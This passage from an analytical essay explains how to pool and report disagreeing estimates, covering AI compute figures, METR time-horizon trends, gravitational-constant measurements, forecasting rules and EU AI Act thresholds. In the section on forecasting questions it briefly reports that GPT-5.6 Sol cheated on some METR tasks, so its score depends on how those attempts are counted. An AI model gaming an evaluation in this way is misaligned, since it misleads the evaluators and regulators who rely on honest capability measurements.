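Most compute estimates multiply their inputs. If the errors are small and independent, the relative errors combine like this:

(s/x)² = (s₁/x₁)² + (s₂/x₂)²

For larger errors it is better to work with logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute by multiplying three numbers:

| Input | Estimate | 90% interval | Uncertain by a factor of | Share of the squared error |
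|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns (million H100 equivalents) | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 | 1.17 | 12% |
| Share of them in operation | 0.69 | 0.55–0.88 | 1.26 | 25% |
| DeepMind's share of those | 0.46 | 0.32–0.67 | 1.45 | 63% |

The natural logarithms of the three factors are about 0.16, 0.24 and 0.37. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.47, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. The formula gives a range of 0.99 to 2.52 million around the estimate of 1.58 million, almost the same as the 1.01 to 2.55 million from Epoch AI's simulation.

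The last column of the table shows where better evidence would help. If Google published an exact count of its chips, the factor would fall only from 1.59 to 1.55. Knowing how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else would reduce it far more.

Shared errors widen the uncertainty on a sum but narrow it on a ratio, because they cancel in the division. Anthropic's 1.19 million H100 equivalents are 68% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for this ratio runs from 43% to 108%, which leaves some chance that Anthropic had more compute than OpenAI. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from 49% to 95%. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more, partly because OpenAI had raised more money. The calculation with independent errors doesn't include this evidence, so it overstates the uncertainty.

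### Pooling two estimates of OpenAI's compute

Adding figures accumulates their errors, but pooling several estimates of one quantity usually reduces them. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at 384,000 H100 equivalents from its power figures and at 506,000 from its spending. Both estimates come mainly from multiplication and division, so it makes sense to pool their logarithms:

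1. The natural logarithms of 384 and 506 (thousand) are 5.95 and 6.23.
2. The 90% intervals are 276,000 to 485,000 and 297,000 to 773,000. Taking the logarithm of the top divided by the bottom, and dividing by 3.3, gives standard errors of 0.17 and 0.29.
3. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared standard error gives the power estimate 74% of the weight and the spending estimate 26%.
4. The weighted average of the logarithms is 6.02, which converts back to about 412,000.
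5. The standard error of the average is about 0.15. Multiplying by 1.645 and converting back gives a factor of 1.27, so the 90% interval is 324,000 to 525,000.

Pooling the original numbers instead of their logarithms gives the slightly lower 404,000 from the earlier calculation.

The spending estimate is about a third higher than the power estimate, an ordinary gap for estimates this imprecise. The two also pass the consistency test on the log scale, again with a ratio of 0.8.

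The interval would be wider if the two calculations shared inputs, such as an assumption about which chips OpenAI rents. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same weights, it would run from about 308,000 to 552,000. The pooled estimate would then be slightly less precise than the power estimate alone.

### Two corrections for sources that disagree

When sources differ by more than their stated errors can explain, the standard pooling formula gives too narrow an interval. The two most common corrections make different assumptions about what the stated errors leave out.

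The physicist Raymond Birge proposed the older one. Suppose there are n sources with figures xᵢ and standard errors sᵢ, and their weighted average is x̄. The total disagreement, measured in standard errors, is

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / sᵢ²

If the stated errors are complete, χ² should be about n − 1. (It is n − 1 instead of n because the average comes from the same figures and so lies a little closer to them than the true value does.) Now suppose that every producer understated its error by the same factor, R. The figures will then scatter R times as widely, and χ² will be about R² × (n − 1). Solving for R gives the Birge ratio:

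R = √(χ² / (n − 1))

Mana, Massa and Predescu (2012), in *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data*, derive the same formula differently. They calculate the probability of each possible factor given the data, and find that the Birge ratio is the most probable.

The correction multiplies every stated error by the Birge ratio, R. The weights and the pooled figure stay the same, but the pooled standard error grows. With two sources, R equals the ratio in the consistency test. For the earlier pair of 100 with a standard error of 5 and 120 with a standard error of 8, R is 2.1. The pooled figure remains 105.6, and its standard error rises from 4.2 to 9.0.

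The random-effects model assumes that each source has a bias of its own in addition to its stated error:

xᵢ = true value + biasᵢ + errorᵢ

The biases vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, which is the dark uncertainty. Each source therefore has a squared error of sᵢ² + τ², and its weight is one over that sum. With two sources, the squared gap between the figures should on average be s₁² + s₂² + 2τ², which gives

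τ² = ((x₁ − x₂)² − s₁² − s₂²) / 2

If the result is negative, the estimate of τ is zero. For 100 and 120, τ² is (400 − 25 − 64) / 2 = 155.5, so τ is about 12.5. Adding 155.5 to both squared errors brings them closer together, and the weight on the first figure falls from 72% to 55%. The pooled figure is 109.0 with a standard error of 10.0. With more than two sources, the most common version of the method uses

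τ² = (χ² − (n − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ)

where each wᵢ is 1/sᵢ², the original weight.

### Sixteen measurements of gravity

Physicists have struggled with this problem for the gravitational constant, which determines how strongly masses attract each other. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, combined 16 measurements made since 1982. The standard deviation of the 16 values is 4.2 times the typical stated error. χ² is 198 when it should be about 15, so the Birge ratio is √(198/15), or 3.6. In units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², the methods give:

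| Method | Pooled value | Standard error | Dark uncertainty (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pooling | 6.67429 | 0.00004 | – |
| Birge ratio | 6.67429 | 0.00014 | – |
| Random effects (DerSimonian–Laird) | 6.67399 | 0.00025 | 0.00056 |
| Random effects (Mandel–Paule) | 6.67380 | 0.00060 | 0.00235 |

The two random-effects rows use the same model and differ only in how they estimate τ, yet one estimate is about four times the other. Merkatas and colleagues compared 14 methods and found that the choice of method alone moved the pooled value by about 78% of its typical standard error. They think a competent statistician could have chosen any of them. Reporting the result of only one method therefore leaves out a source of uncertainty.

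The pooled values differ because the two corrections weight the measurements differently. With the Birge ratio, the two most precise measurements, both from 2018, have 47% of the weight, and the four least precise have less than 1% between them. With the first random-effects estimate, these shares are about 17% and 10%.

Some of the dark uncertainty later turned out to come from mistakes. One team had applied the same correction twice. Another had miscalculated two effects, and fixing them raised its stated error from 0.00014 to 0.00025. As with national accounts, looking for specific mistakes comes before any statistical adjustment.

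### What happens when the model is wrong

Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, describe an earlier simulation study in which researchers generated data with either the random-effects model or the Birge model and analysed them with the other. When all the stated errors were too small by the same factor, the random-effects intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended. When each source had its own bias, the Birge intervals contained it far less often.

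This makes random effects the safer default, but the weights become more equal as τ grows, so an evaluator who ran 20 tasks may count almost as much as one who ran 2,000. If the small evaluation was also done carelessly, its bias moves the result more than it would under the Birge method.

With enough sources, the data can indicate which model fits better. In Bodnar and Eriksson's simulations, their selection method usually identified the right model once there were ten sources. With five sources and independent errors, it selected random effects whichever model had produced the data. They also applied it to the 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, and it selected the Birge model in 107 of 120 comparisons. Mana and colleagues found the opposite for 17 values of the Planck constant, where the evidence for a common added variance (random effects) was almost 400 times as strong as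 the evidence for a common factor (the Birge model). The model that fits one set of measurements better may therefore not fit the next one better, and two or three AI figures are too few to show which model applies.

Neither correction works well when a single source is precise and badly wrong. In 1998 the gravitational data included a very precise measurement far from the others, and researchers later found a large systematic error in it. Trassinelli and Maxton show that the weighted average for that year was 6.6827, compared with about 6.6743 today. The Birge ratio of 23.6 raised the standard error from 0.0003 to 0.0063 but did not change the average. Their method treats each stated error as a lower limit and lets the true error be larger by a different amount for each source. It gives 6.6736 with a standard error of 0.0008. When the data are consistent, the method produces an interval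 about twice as wide as necessary.

### Why two or three sources are not enough

Dixson and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the width of a line on a computer chip and got 12.9, 13.4 and 12.6 nanometres, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.2 or 0.3. A random-effects model gives a combined width of 13.0, plus or minus 0.8. The estimated dark uncertainty, which is the variation between results that their stated uncertainties don't explain, is 0.5 nanometres, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.3. Pooling the results as if they were consistent would understate the total uncertainty by a factor of up to five.

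Estimating a spread from very few figures is hard even in ideal conditions. Suppose that all sources state equal errors and that their total errors, stated and dark together, follow a bell curve. The 90% interval for the size of a typical total error then depends on the number of sources:

| Number of sources | Top of the interval divided by the bottom |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 3.7 |
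| 10 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1.9 |

For the pair of 100 and 120, the dark uncertainty could be anything from about 3 to about 225. The estimate of 12.5 is an easily calculated value in that range. An analyst who trusted only the gap between the two figures would have to report a 90% interval of 110 plus or minus 63, using the t-distribution, which allows for an unknown spread. One version of the Birge method, which Trassinelli and Maxton describe, also allows for an unknown spread by multiplying the Birge ratio by √((n − 1)/(n − 3)). This adds 7% with 16 sources and 73% with four, but gives no finite answer with three or fewer.

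Agreement between two sources is equally weak evidence. If the dark uncertainty is as large as the stated errors, two sources will pass the consistency test 84% of the time, and the formula for τ² will give zero about half the time. Widening the errors just enough to pass the test is not enough. In the chip example, Dixson and colleagues found that the test stopped detecting a problem after they added only a quarter of the estimated dark variance. They advise assuming that a few results are inconsistent unless there is separate evidence that they are consistent.

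With so few figures, the size of the dark uncertainty has to be estimated from other evidence, such as earlier comparisons of the same kind. Someone combining two coding scores could use the differences evaluators have already measured between harnesses, and someone combining two chip counts could use the size of past revisions. These substitutes are imperfect but better than an estimate of zero.

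### Pooling the 42% and the 75%

Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, and its power capacity at the end of the year was about 75% of OpenAI's. To pool these ratios, an analyst needs an error estimate for each. Epoch AI allows 20% either way for Anthropic's reported spending. Allowing the same for OpenAI's gives a 90% interval of 32% to 54% for the spending ratio. If the errors are independent, Epoch AI's ranges for the two companies' power capacity give an interval of 50% to 111% for the power ratio. The two ratios are then 2.0 standard errors apart, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance.

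| Method | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pooling | 50% | 40–62% |
| Birge ratio | 50% | 32–77% |
| Random effects | 55% | 34–88% |

The last two intervals contain both original ratios, but they are too narrow because both methods estimate the extra error from a single gap and then treat that estimate as exact.

A more serious problem is that 50% or 55% may not describe any real quantity. The 42% is a share of money spent over twelve months, and the 75% is a share of electrical capacity on one day. Both ratios could be correct, given Anthropic's growth late in the year and its cheaper chips. In that case the pooled value is too high for spending and too low for power, and changing the width of its interval won't correct that. The random-effects model allows each source to measure something slightly different, as Merkatas and colleagues point out,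 but its average is then the centre of a hypothetical population of such quantities. Physicists can accept this when the differences arise by accident from their equipment. A legislator who wants to know how much compute Anthropic has should use an estimate of compute, such as the 68% from Epoch AI's two totals, and leave the other two ratios unpooled.

### Keeping both peaks

Averaging the sources' figures works well when their errors partly cancel. But sometimes one source is right and the other is wrong, and then a value halfway between their figures is less likely than either one. A mixture represents this by averaging the sources' probability distributions instead of their figures. In a simulation, the computer picks a source at random and then draws a value from that source's distribution.

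For figures of 100 and 120, a mixture with equal weights has a peak near each figure and a 90% interval of 94 to 130. For Anthropic's ratios, the peaks are near 42% and 75%, and the interval is 34% to 102%. A mixture still makes sense only if both sources are meant to measure the same thing.

A mixture (also called a linear opinion pool) does not become narrower as more sources agree, because it does not rely on their errors cancelling. For the gravitational constant, it gives a standard error of 0.00117, about eight times that of the Birge method. This is far too wide if the 16 experiments' errors are independent. Mixtures work best when one of two distinct possibilities must be true, such as OpenAI's power figures covering either IT equipment only or whole facilities. Epoch AI's simulation draws from both possibilities.

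The full distribution also shows when an average would mislead. Trassinelli and Maxton found two distinct peaks in the measurements of the proton's radius and concluded that no weighted average was suitable. They add that when two sources have equal errors, any averaging method must choose the midpoint, because the problem is symmetrical.

### Plain bounds

The simplest alternative is to report the lowest and highest figures without attaching a probability to the range. This requires no model, and it works well when something rules out a true value outside the range, as with METR's lowest and highest time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

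The range between two sources can easily miss the true value. If both sources are unbiased and their errors are independent, each is equally likely to be too high or too low. Both will be too high 25% of the time and both too low 25% of the time, so the true value lies outside their range half the time. With three sources it lies outside 25% of the time, and with five about 6% of the time. Shared errors raise these chances. A range of 42% to 75% should therefore carry a label such as "range of two published ratios", so that readers don't mistake it for a 90% interval.

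Bounds also widen quickly in calculations. Adding up the lower ends and the upper ends separately for the four AI developers gives 3.7 to 8.1 million, the same range as if all their errors were fully shared.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates several related quantities together, so that data on each one informs the estimates of the others. The random-effects model is a simple example with one level of sources. Evaluation results often have more levels, because attempts belong to tasks, tasks belong to categories, and several AI models take the same test. The UK AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical models to data from AI evaluations, including small evaluations.

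Suppose that a model solves 60% of the tasks in a typical category, and that its true success rates in different categories have a standard deviation of 10 points. In one category it solves 9 tasks out of 10. With so few tasks, chance alone gives a standard error of about 15 points. The hierarchical estimate weights the category's own score by

τ² / (τ² + s²) = 10² / (10² + 15.5²) ≈ 0.29

and the typical rate by the remaining 0.71, which gives 69% instead of 90%. If the model had solved 90 tasks out of 100, the standard error would be about 5 points and the estimate 84%. Small samples move a long way towards the average, and large ones mostly keep their own result.

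The same approach helps with dark uncertainty. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both tested four models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with gaps of 1.2 to 3.8 points between their scores. A single gap is almost no use for estimating the errors behind it. If the errors are similar for all four models, though, the gaps can be analysed together, which gives an estimated total error of about 2 points for a typical score, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 5.0 points. That interval is still wide, but its top is less than four times its bottom, compared with 31 times for a single gap.

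Merkatas and colleagues built a hierarchical model for the gravitational constant that allows two levels of dark uncertainty, 0.0004 and 0.0011. Measurements close to the consensus mostly get the smaller one, and distant measurements mostly get the larger one. They use two levels because a single level would also penalize the measurements that agree. The result, 6.67408 with a standard error of 0.00024, is about as precise as with ordinary random effects. For AI figures, this approach could give the wrong sources more weight. Several sources may agree only because they copied the same assumption, and the model would then give them more weight and give less to the one source that had checked it.

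Hierarchical models rely on the assumption that the things they group are similar. If an AI system is unusually good at one type of hacking, the hierarchical model in the invented example would pull its real 90% down to 69%. In a safety assessment, that could hide the ability an evaluator was looking for, so the assessment should show the raw score next to the adjusted one.

### Errors that every source shares

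All of these methods estimate errors from the differences between sources. An error common to every source cancels out of those differences, as it does in the consistency test, so it does not affect the Birge ratio, the estimate of τ or the distance between two peaks. Dixson and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound.

Adding more sources doesn't help either. Suppose that each source has an independent standard error of 10, and that all of them also share an error with a typical size of 5. The average of n sources then has a standard error of

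√(10²/n + 5²)

The uncertainty on the combined figure is 7.1 with four sources and 5.1 with a hundred. It cannot fall below 5, however many sources are combined. An analyst who knew only the independent errors would report an uncertainty of 5 with four sources and 1 with a hundred.

Henry Cavendish seems to have allowed for this in 1798, when he measured the density of the Earth 23 times with the same apparatus and wire. According to Merkatas and colleagues, he judged the accuracy of his result by the full spread of the measurements. The modern standard error of the average would have been just over a fifth of their standard deviation. Merkatas and colleagues use his density to calculate a gravitational constant within about 0.3% of the modern value, so even the standard error would have been large enough to cover the difference, but he couldn't have known that from 23 readings of one instrument.

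An analyst can look for shared errors by listing the inputs the sources share and changing them one at a time. If a 10% change in an assumed chip price moves every estimate by 10%, the analyst should pool the estimates and then add the uncertainty about that price to the final interval as a separate term. The size of that term has to come from evidence about prices, because it can't be worked out from the estimates. Adding a source that uses different inputs is better still, as long as it doesn't omit the same things. For example, OpenAI's power and spending figures probably both omit the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and only a separate figure from Microsoft or OpenAI could show how many there are.

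## How should reports and forecasts use figures that still disagree?

A report can use a disputed figure if it lists the competing values beside it and explains why that figure was chosen. A forecast also needs a rule, written in advance, for which value will be used to judge it.

### A layout for one disputed figure

Six entries are enough to record a disagreement between sources: the quantity being estimated, each source's figure and its date, the signed difference between the figures, the known causes of that difference, the headline figure and the reason for choosing it, and a rule for revising it. The example here is the length of research task that AI agents can do on their own.

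OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete real tasks from its own research. From such data, Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. His figure is higher than OpenAI's own because he allows for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. He compares it with an estimate based on METR's tests, which is almost 9 hours, or 33 times as long. That estimate is a rough one, inferred from a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for a model that METR has not tested. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five points on the index.

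| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Length of research task, in skilled-human time, that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time without help, autumn 2026 |
| Values and vintages | Internal: about 16 minutes (OpenAI's data of November 2026, adjusted by Naam). Benchmark: about 9 hours (METR's results extended by Naam, November 2026) |
| Signed difference | Benchmark minus internal: about +8.5 hours, a ratio of 33 |
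| Known causes | People who know the field may be up to 10 times faster than those METR timed. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work, by an unknown amount |
| Headline and reason | 16 minutes, because it comes from the work in question |
| Revision | Replace it when OpenAI publishes a later month with the same method. Start a new series if the method changes, and keep the old values with their dates |

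The ratio is more useful than the difference in hours because the effects of the causes multiply. Dividing 33 by 10 leaves a factor of at least 3.3 for tidier tasks and everything else. Naam finds a similar gap at Google, where the internal figure is about 9 minutes and the benchmark estimate is 41 times as long. He argues that popular forecasts are too fast, but his adjustment to OpenAI's data makes the gap smaller, which makes him more credible.

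The choice of headline figure depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how well models handle clearly specified programming tasks should use the benchmark, and Naam accepts that the charts may be accurate for such tasks.

The author should write down the rule for handling revisions before the next figure arrives, because it is tempting to change sources when a new value is inconvenient. When a revision comes, the United Nations draft on communicating statistics advises separating its effect on levels from its effect on growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* changed both when it introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. The new tasks raised GPT-5's 50% time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The distinction matters because a company choosing a model cares about the change in level, while a forecaster cares mostly about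 the change in growth.

### How readers respond to ranges and disagreement

Telling readers that a number was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in it and its source in five experiments, though writers may leave out a range because they fear losing that trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiments, which involved 5,780people and included one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a topic such as immigration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, and their trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words.

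People can respond differently to sources that disagree than to sources that agree on a range. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?*, asked American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and fires. In one version, two experts agreed on the probability of a loss. In another, they agreed only on a range, and in a third, they gave different precise probabilities. The insurers tended to charge more in the second and third versions than in the first. For floods and hurricanes, they charged more for disagreement than for a shared range, but for fires they charged less.

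*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found a similar contrast across many studies. Error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect on audiences, while reports that scientists disagreed tended to have negative effects.

This evidence supports printing numbers instead of "roughly" or "uncertain". It also suggests explaining why figures disagree when the cause is known, since readers may otherwise assume that somebody was careless. However, these experiments did not test a layout like the one above. Readers can also trust a range without understanding it, for example by mistaking "16 minutes to 9 hours" for a 90% interval.

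### Why growth is often safer than levels

If a source's figures are always too high by the same factor, the error cancels out of its growth rate. If last year's figure comes from a source with a different bias, the ratio of the two biases distorts the growth rate.

METR's data show that estimates of growth can be much more stable than estimates of the time horizons themselves. METR calculates the difficulty of a task from the time people took to complete it and treats that time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in these times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could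 also change if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Splicing old and new measurements can make progress look like decline. In January, METR remeasured GPT-5 on the new tasks but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, the later model. A chart using the latest value for each would show 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 122 for Sonnet 4.5, a fall of 43%. On the old tasks, GPT-5 had 138 minutes and Sonnet 4.5 had 122, a 12% difference that is tiny compared with their error intervals.

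A change of method can alter measured growth rates even when one organisation produces all the figures. When METR moved to a new task suite, its estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes while its estimate for GPT-5 rose, so no constant factor converts one series to the other. Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It notes that the new doubling time lies within the old one's error interval, but that this interval assumes an entirely new set of tasks. Because 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks were also in the old one, the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

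The bias can also grow as models approach the limit of a test. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the publicly available tasks changes most models' 50% time horizons by 5–10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest-scoring model, it cuts the time horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

An error in the latest value affects the estimated doubling time less when the data cover a longer period. Lowering the latest value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. If the original estimate is 131 days per doubling, this change lengthens it to about 139 days when the data cover two years, and to about 246 days when they cover three months.

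### One year from METR's January table

The longest 50% time horizon in METR's January 2026 table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the doubling time is d days, the projection for t days later is

time horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(t/d)

METR gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Projection | With a starting value 20% lower |
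|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days (about 89) | 17.4-fold | 93 hours | 74 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days (about 131) | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | 30 hours |
| 2019 | 196.5 days (about 196) | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | 15 hours |

METR fits its trends to release dates, so the year begins in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 was released, not when the table was published.

The 2019 trend mixes old and new measurements, because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running them on the new tasks. The 2024 trend covers the shortest period, and METR gives no error interval for it. A report could therefore reasonably use the 2023 trend's 37 hours as its headline figure and label 19 to 93 hours as the range of the three trends. Someone who expects the faster pace since 2024 to last has a reason to prefer 93 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong,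 predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

The starting value is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which gives a range of 20 to 84 hours around the 37-hour figure. The interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a narrower range of 26 to 57 hours.

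METR corrected its calculations on 3 March 2026. Its program had included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The last column of the table applies the full 20% to the starting value. This is approximate because the correction changed older models less, which also lengthened the doubling times slightly. A forecaster should rerun the projection from the corrected data.

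The limits of the test matter more than this correction. METR has warned since May 2026 on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more. All three original projections are above 16 hours, so the tasks used to produce the trends could not reliably show which projection was right.

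Near this limit, the values depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's result as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better. This is because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. In METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors cautioned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

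Later measurements do not settle the disagreement. For Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, the three trends implied a time horizon of between 7 and 9.5 hours. METR measured 12 hours, which is above all three but well within the uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee recalls that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and says that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative. METR did not consider its June values for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

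METR changed its test again in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR's staff would find useful. None of the models' designs met that standard. The longer tasks raise the test's upper limit, but the open-ended ones also change what it measures.

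A new value of 40 hours would therefore not confirm the January projection of 37. A better check would compare a late-2026 model with Opus 4.5 on the same new tasks and see whether growth is closer to 17-fold, 7-fold or 4-fold. Forecasters can prepare for changes in the tasks by recording projected growth as well as projected hours.

### Other readings of METR's data

Several analysts have calculated their own trends from METR's results. The LessWrong post puts growth at about 10-fold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. That figure is based on the same models, tasks and attempts as METR's estimates of 89 and 131 days, so it does not independently confirm either one.

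Reanalyses can still find errors in the method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. METR's model assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Fithian finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises almost steadily. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold increases.

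In METR's table, GPT-4 is at about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at 60 minutes in early 2025. Models crossed the easy stretch in those two years, which may have made the trend since 2023 look faster than the underlying progress. They have now passed that stretch, so on this evidence alone a forecaster should lean towards the slower projections.

News summaries can also make the faster trend seem better supported than it is. Newsroom America writes that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but METR's original estimate was about seven months.

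Independent evidence has to come from other tasks. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to these two groups, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical task lengths, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is between METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days, although the horizon itself is far shorter than METR's.

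This supports METR's growth rate only weakly, because it rests on two groups of tasks and researchers may give agents different work as they learn what agents do well. Naam looks at 80% success between June and October and finds much slower growth than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. The choice of success rate and months can therefore change the conclusion, even within OpenAI's data.

### Forecasting questions that can resolve either way

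Based on METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer to a question such as "Will METR report a 50% time horizon above 32 hours in 2026?" would be no if cheating counts as failure (11.3 hours) and yes if METR discards the disputed attempts (71 hours).

A forecast on such a question depends on the forecaster's beliefs about both AI and which rule the referee will apply. For example, a forecaster might see a 30% chance that some model passes 32 hours under the strict rule and an 80% chance under the lenient one. If the referee has a 60% chance of applying the strict rule, the forecast should be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%. Readers can learn little about either the models or the rule from the 50% alone.

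Forecasting platforms have different ways of dealing with this:

- Metaculus, where people forecast for points, states the source and deadline in each question's resolution criteria. It resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, for example because reports conflict. If the facts are clear but the question failed to cover them, it annuls the question. Forecasters get no score in either case.
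- Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on outcomes, names a source in the contract, often an official release. Its contracts on economic data generally ignore revisions published after they expire. This settles bets quickly, but an early figure can decide the payout even if the agency later corrects it.
- Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based market, lets someone propose an outcome and put up a bond. Others can dispute the proposal, and holders of a separate crypto token vote if the dispute continues.

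Under Metaculus's distinction, the question about Sol qualifies for annulment because METR's values are public but the question does not say which one counts.

A forecasting question needs to do more than name METR as its source, because METR does not promise to test every important model. Its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon. If a question resolves to "no" whenever METR publishes nothing, an unmeasured model counts as a weak one. The version of the estimate also matters. If METR later cuts a value of 35 hours by 20%, it becomes 28 hours, which changes the answer to a question whose threshold lies between the two.

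A better version of the question would be "On 31 December 2027, will METR's time horizon page show a point estimate above 32 hours at 50% success for any public model, with cheating counted as failure?" Under its resolution rules, the newest task suite would apply, a value would count even if METR marks it as unreliable, and the question would be void if METR had added no model in the previous six months. Other choices are defensible, as long as forecasters know them before they answer.

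### Deciding whether a model is above a threshold

Regulators still have to make a decision when the figures are unclear. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then notify the European Commission. Suppose an outside group estimates that a model's training used 8 × 10²⁴ operations, with a 90% interval from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵.

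If the error follows a bell curve on the log scale, its standard error is ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.42. The threshold is ln(10/8), or 0.22, above the estimate. That is 0.53 standard errors, so there is about a 30% chance that the model is above the threshold.

A regulator could act on the central value, the upper bound or the probability that a model is above the line. Using the probability requires a cutoff, which depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If missing a model above the line is four times as bad as acting against one below it, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. At a 30% chance, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from acting and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from not acting.

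| Rule | Decision at 8 × 10²⁴ | Acts if the chance is above | Lowest estimate that leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central value | Don't act | 50% | 10 × 10²⁴ |
| Probability, with costs of 4 to 1 | Act | 20% | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Upper bound of the 90% interval | Act | 5% | 5 × 10²⁴ |

All three are probability rules with different cutoffs. Acting on the central value makes sense if missing a model and raising a false alarm are equally bad, and acting on the upper bound makes sense if missing a model is 19 times as bad. It is better to state openly how bad each mistake would be than to hide that judgment in the choice of bound, although people will disagree about it.

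The probability rule is also less sensitive to a group understating its error. If the error is a factor of three instead of two, the probability of being above the line rises only from 30% to 37%, while the upper bound rises from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁵. Under the upper-bound rule, an outside group could bring almost any large model above the line by reporting a wide enough error range.

Better evidence can change the decision without changing the estimate. If the developer's records confirm 8 × 10²⁴ to within a factor of 1.2, the upper bound falls to 9.6 × 10²⁴, the chance of exceeding the threshold falls to about 2%, and none of the three rules leads to action. A developer below the threshold therefore has a reason to share its records under the probability and upper-bound rules, but not under the central-value rule, where the outside estimate was already low enough to avoid action.

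Suppose a second group estimates 1.3 × 10²⁵, with an interval of the same relative width. Under the central-value rule, the regulator would reach opposite conclusions depending on which group it believes. The second group's figure implies a 73% chance of exceeding the line. If the two groups are equally credible and one of them has used a wrong input, the regulator can average their probabilities to get 52%.

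The cutoff should also depend on the action. Asking a company for its training records takes little effort, so a 30% chance is ample reason to ask. A fine for failing to notify the Commission needs much stronger evidence, which the records could provide.
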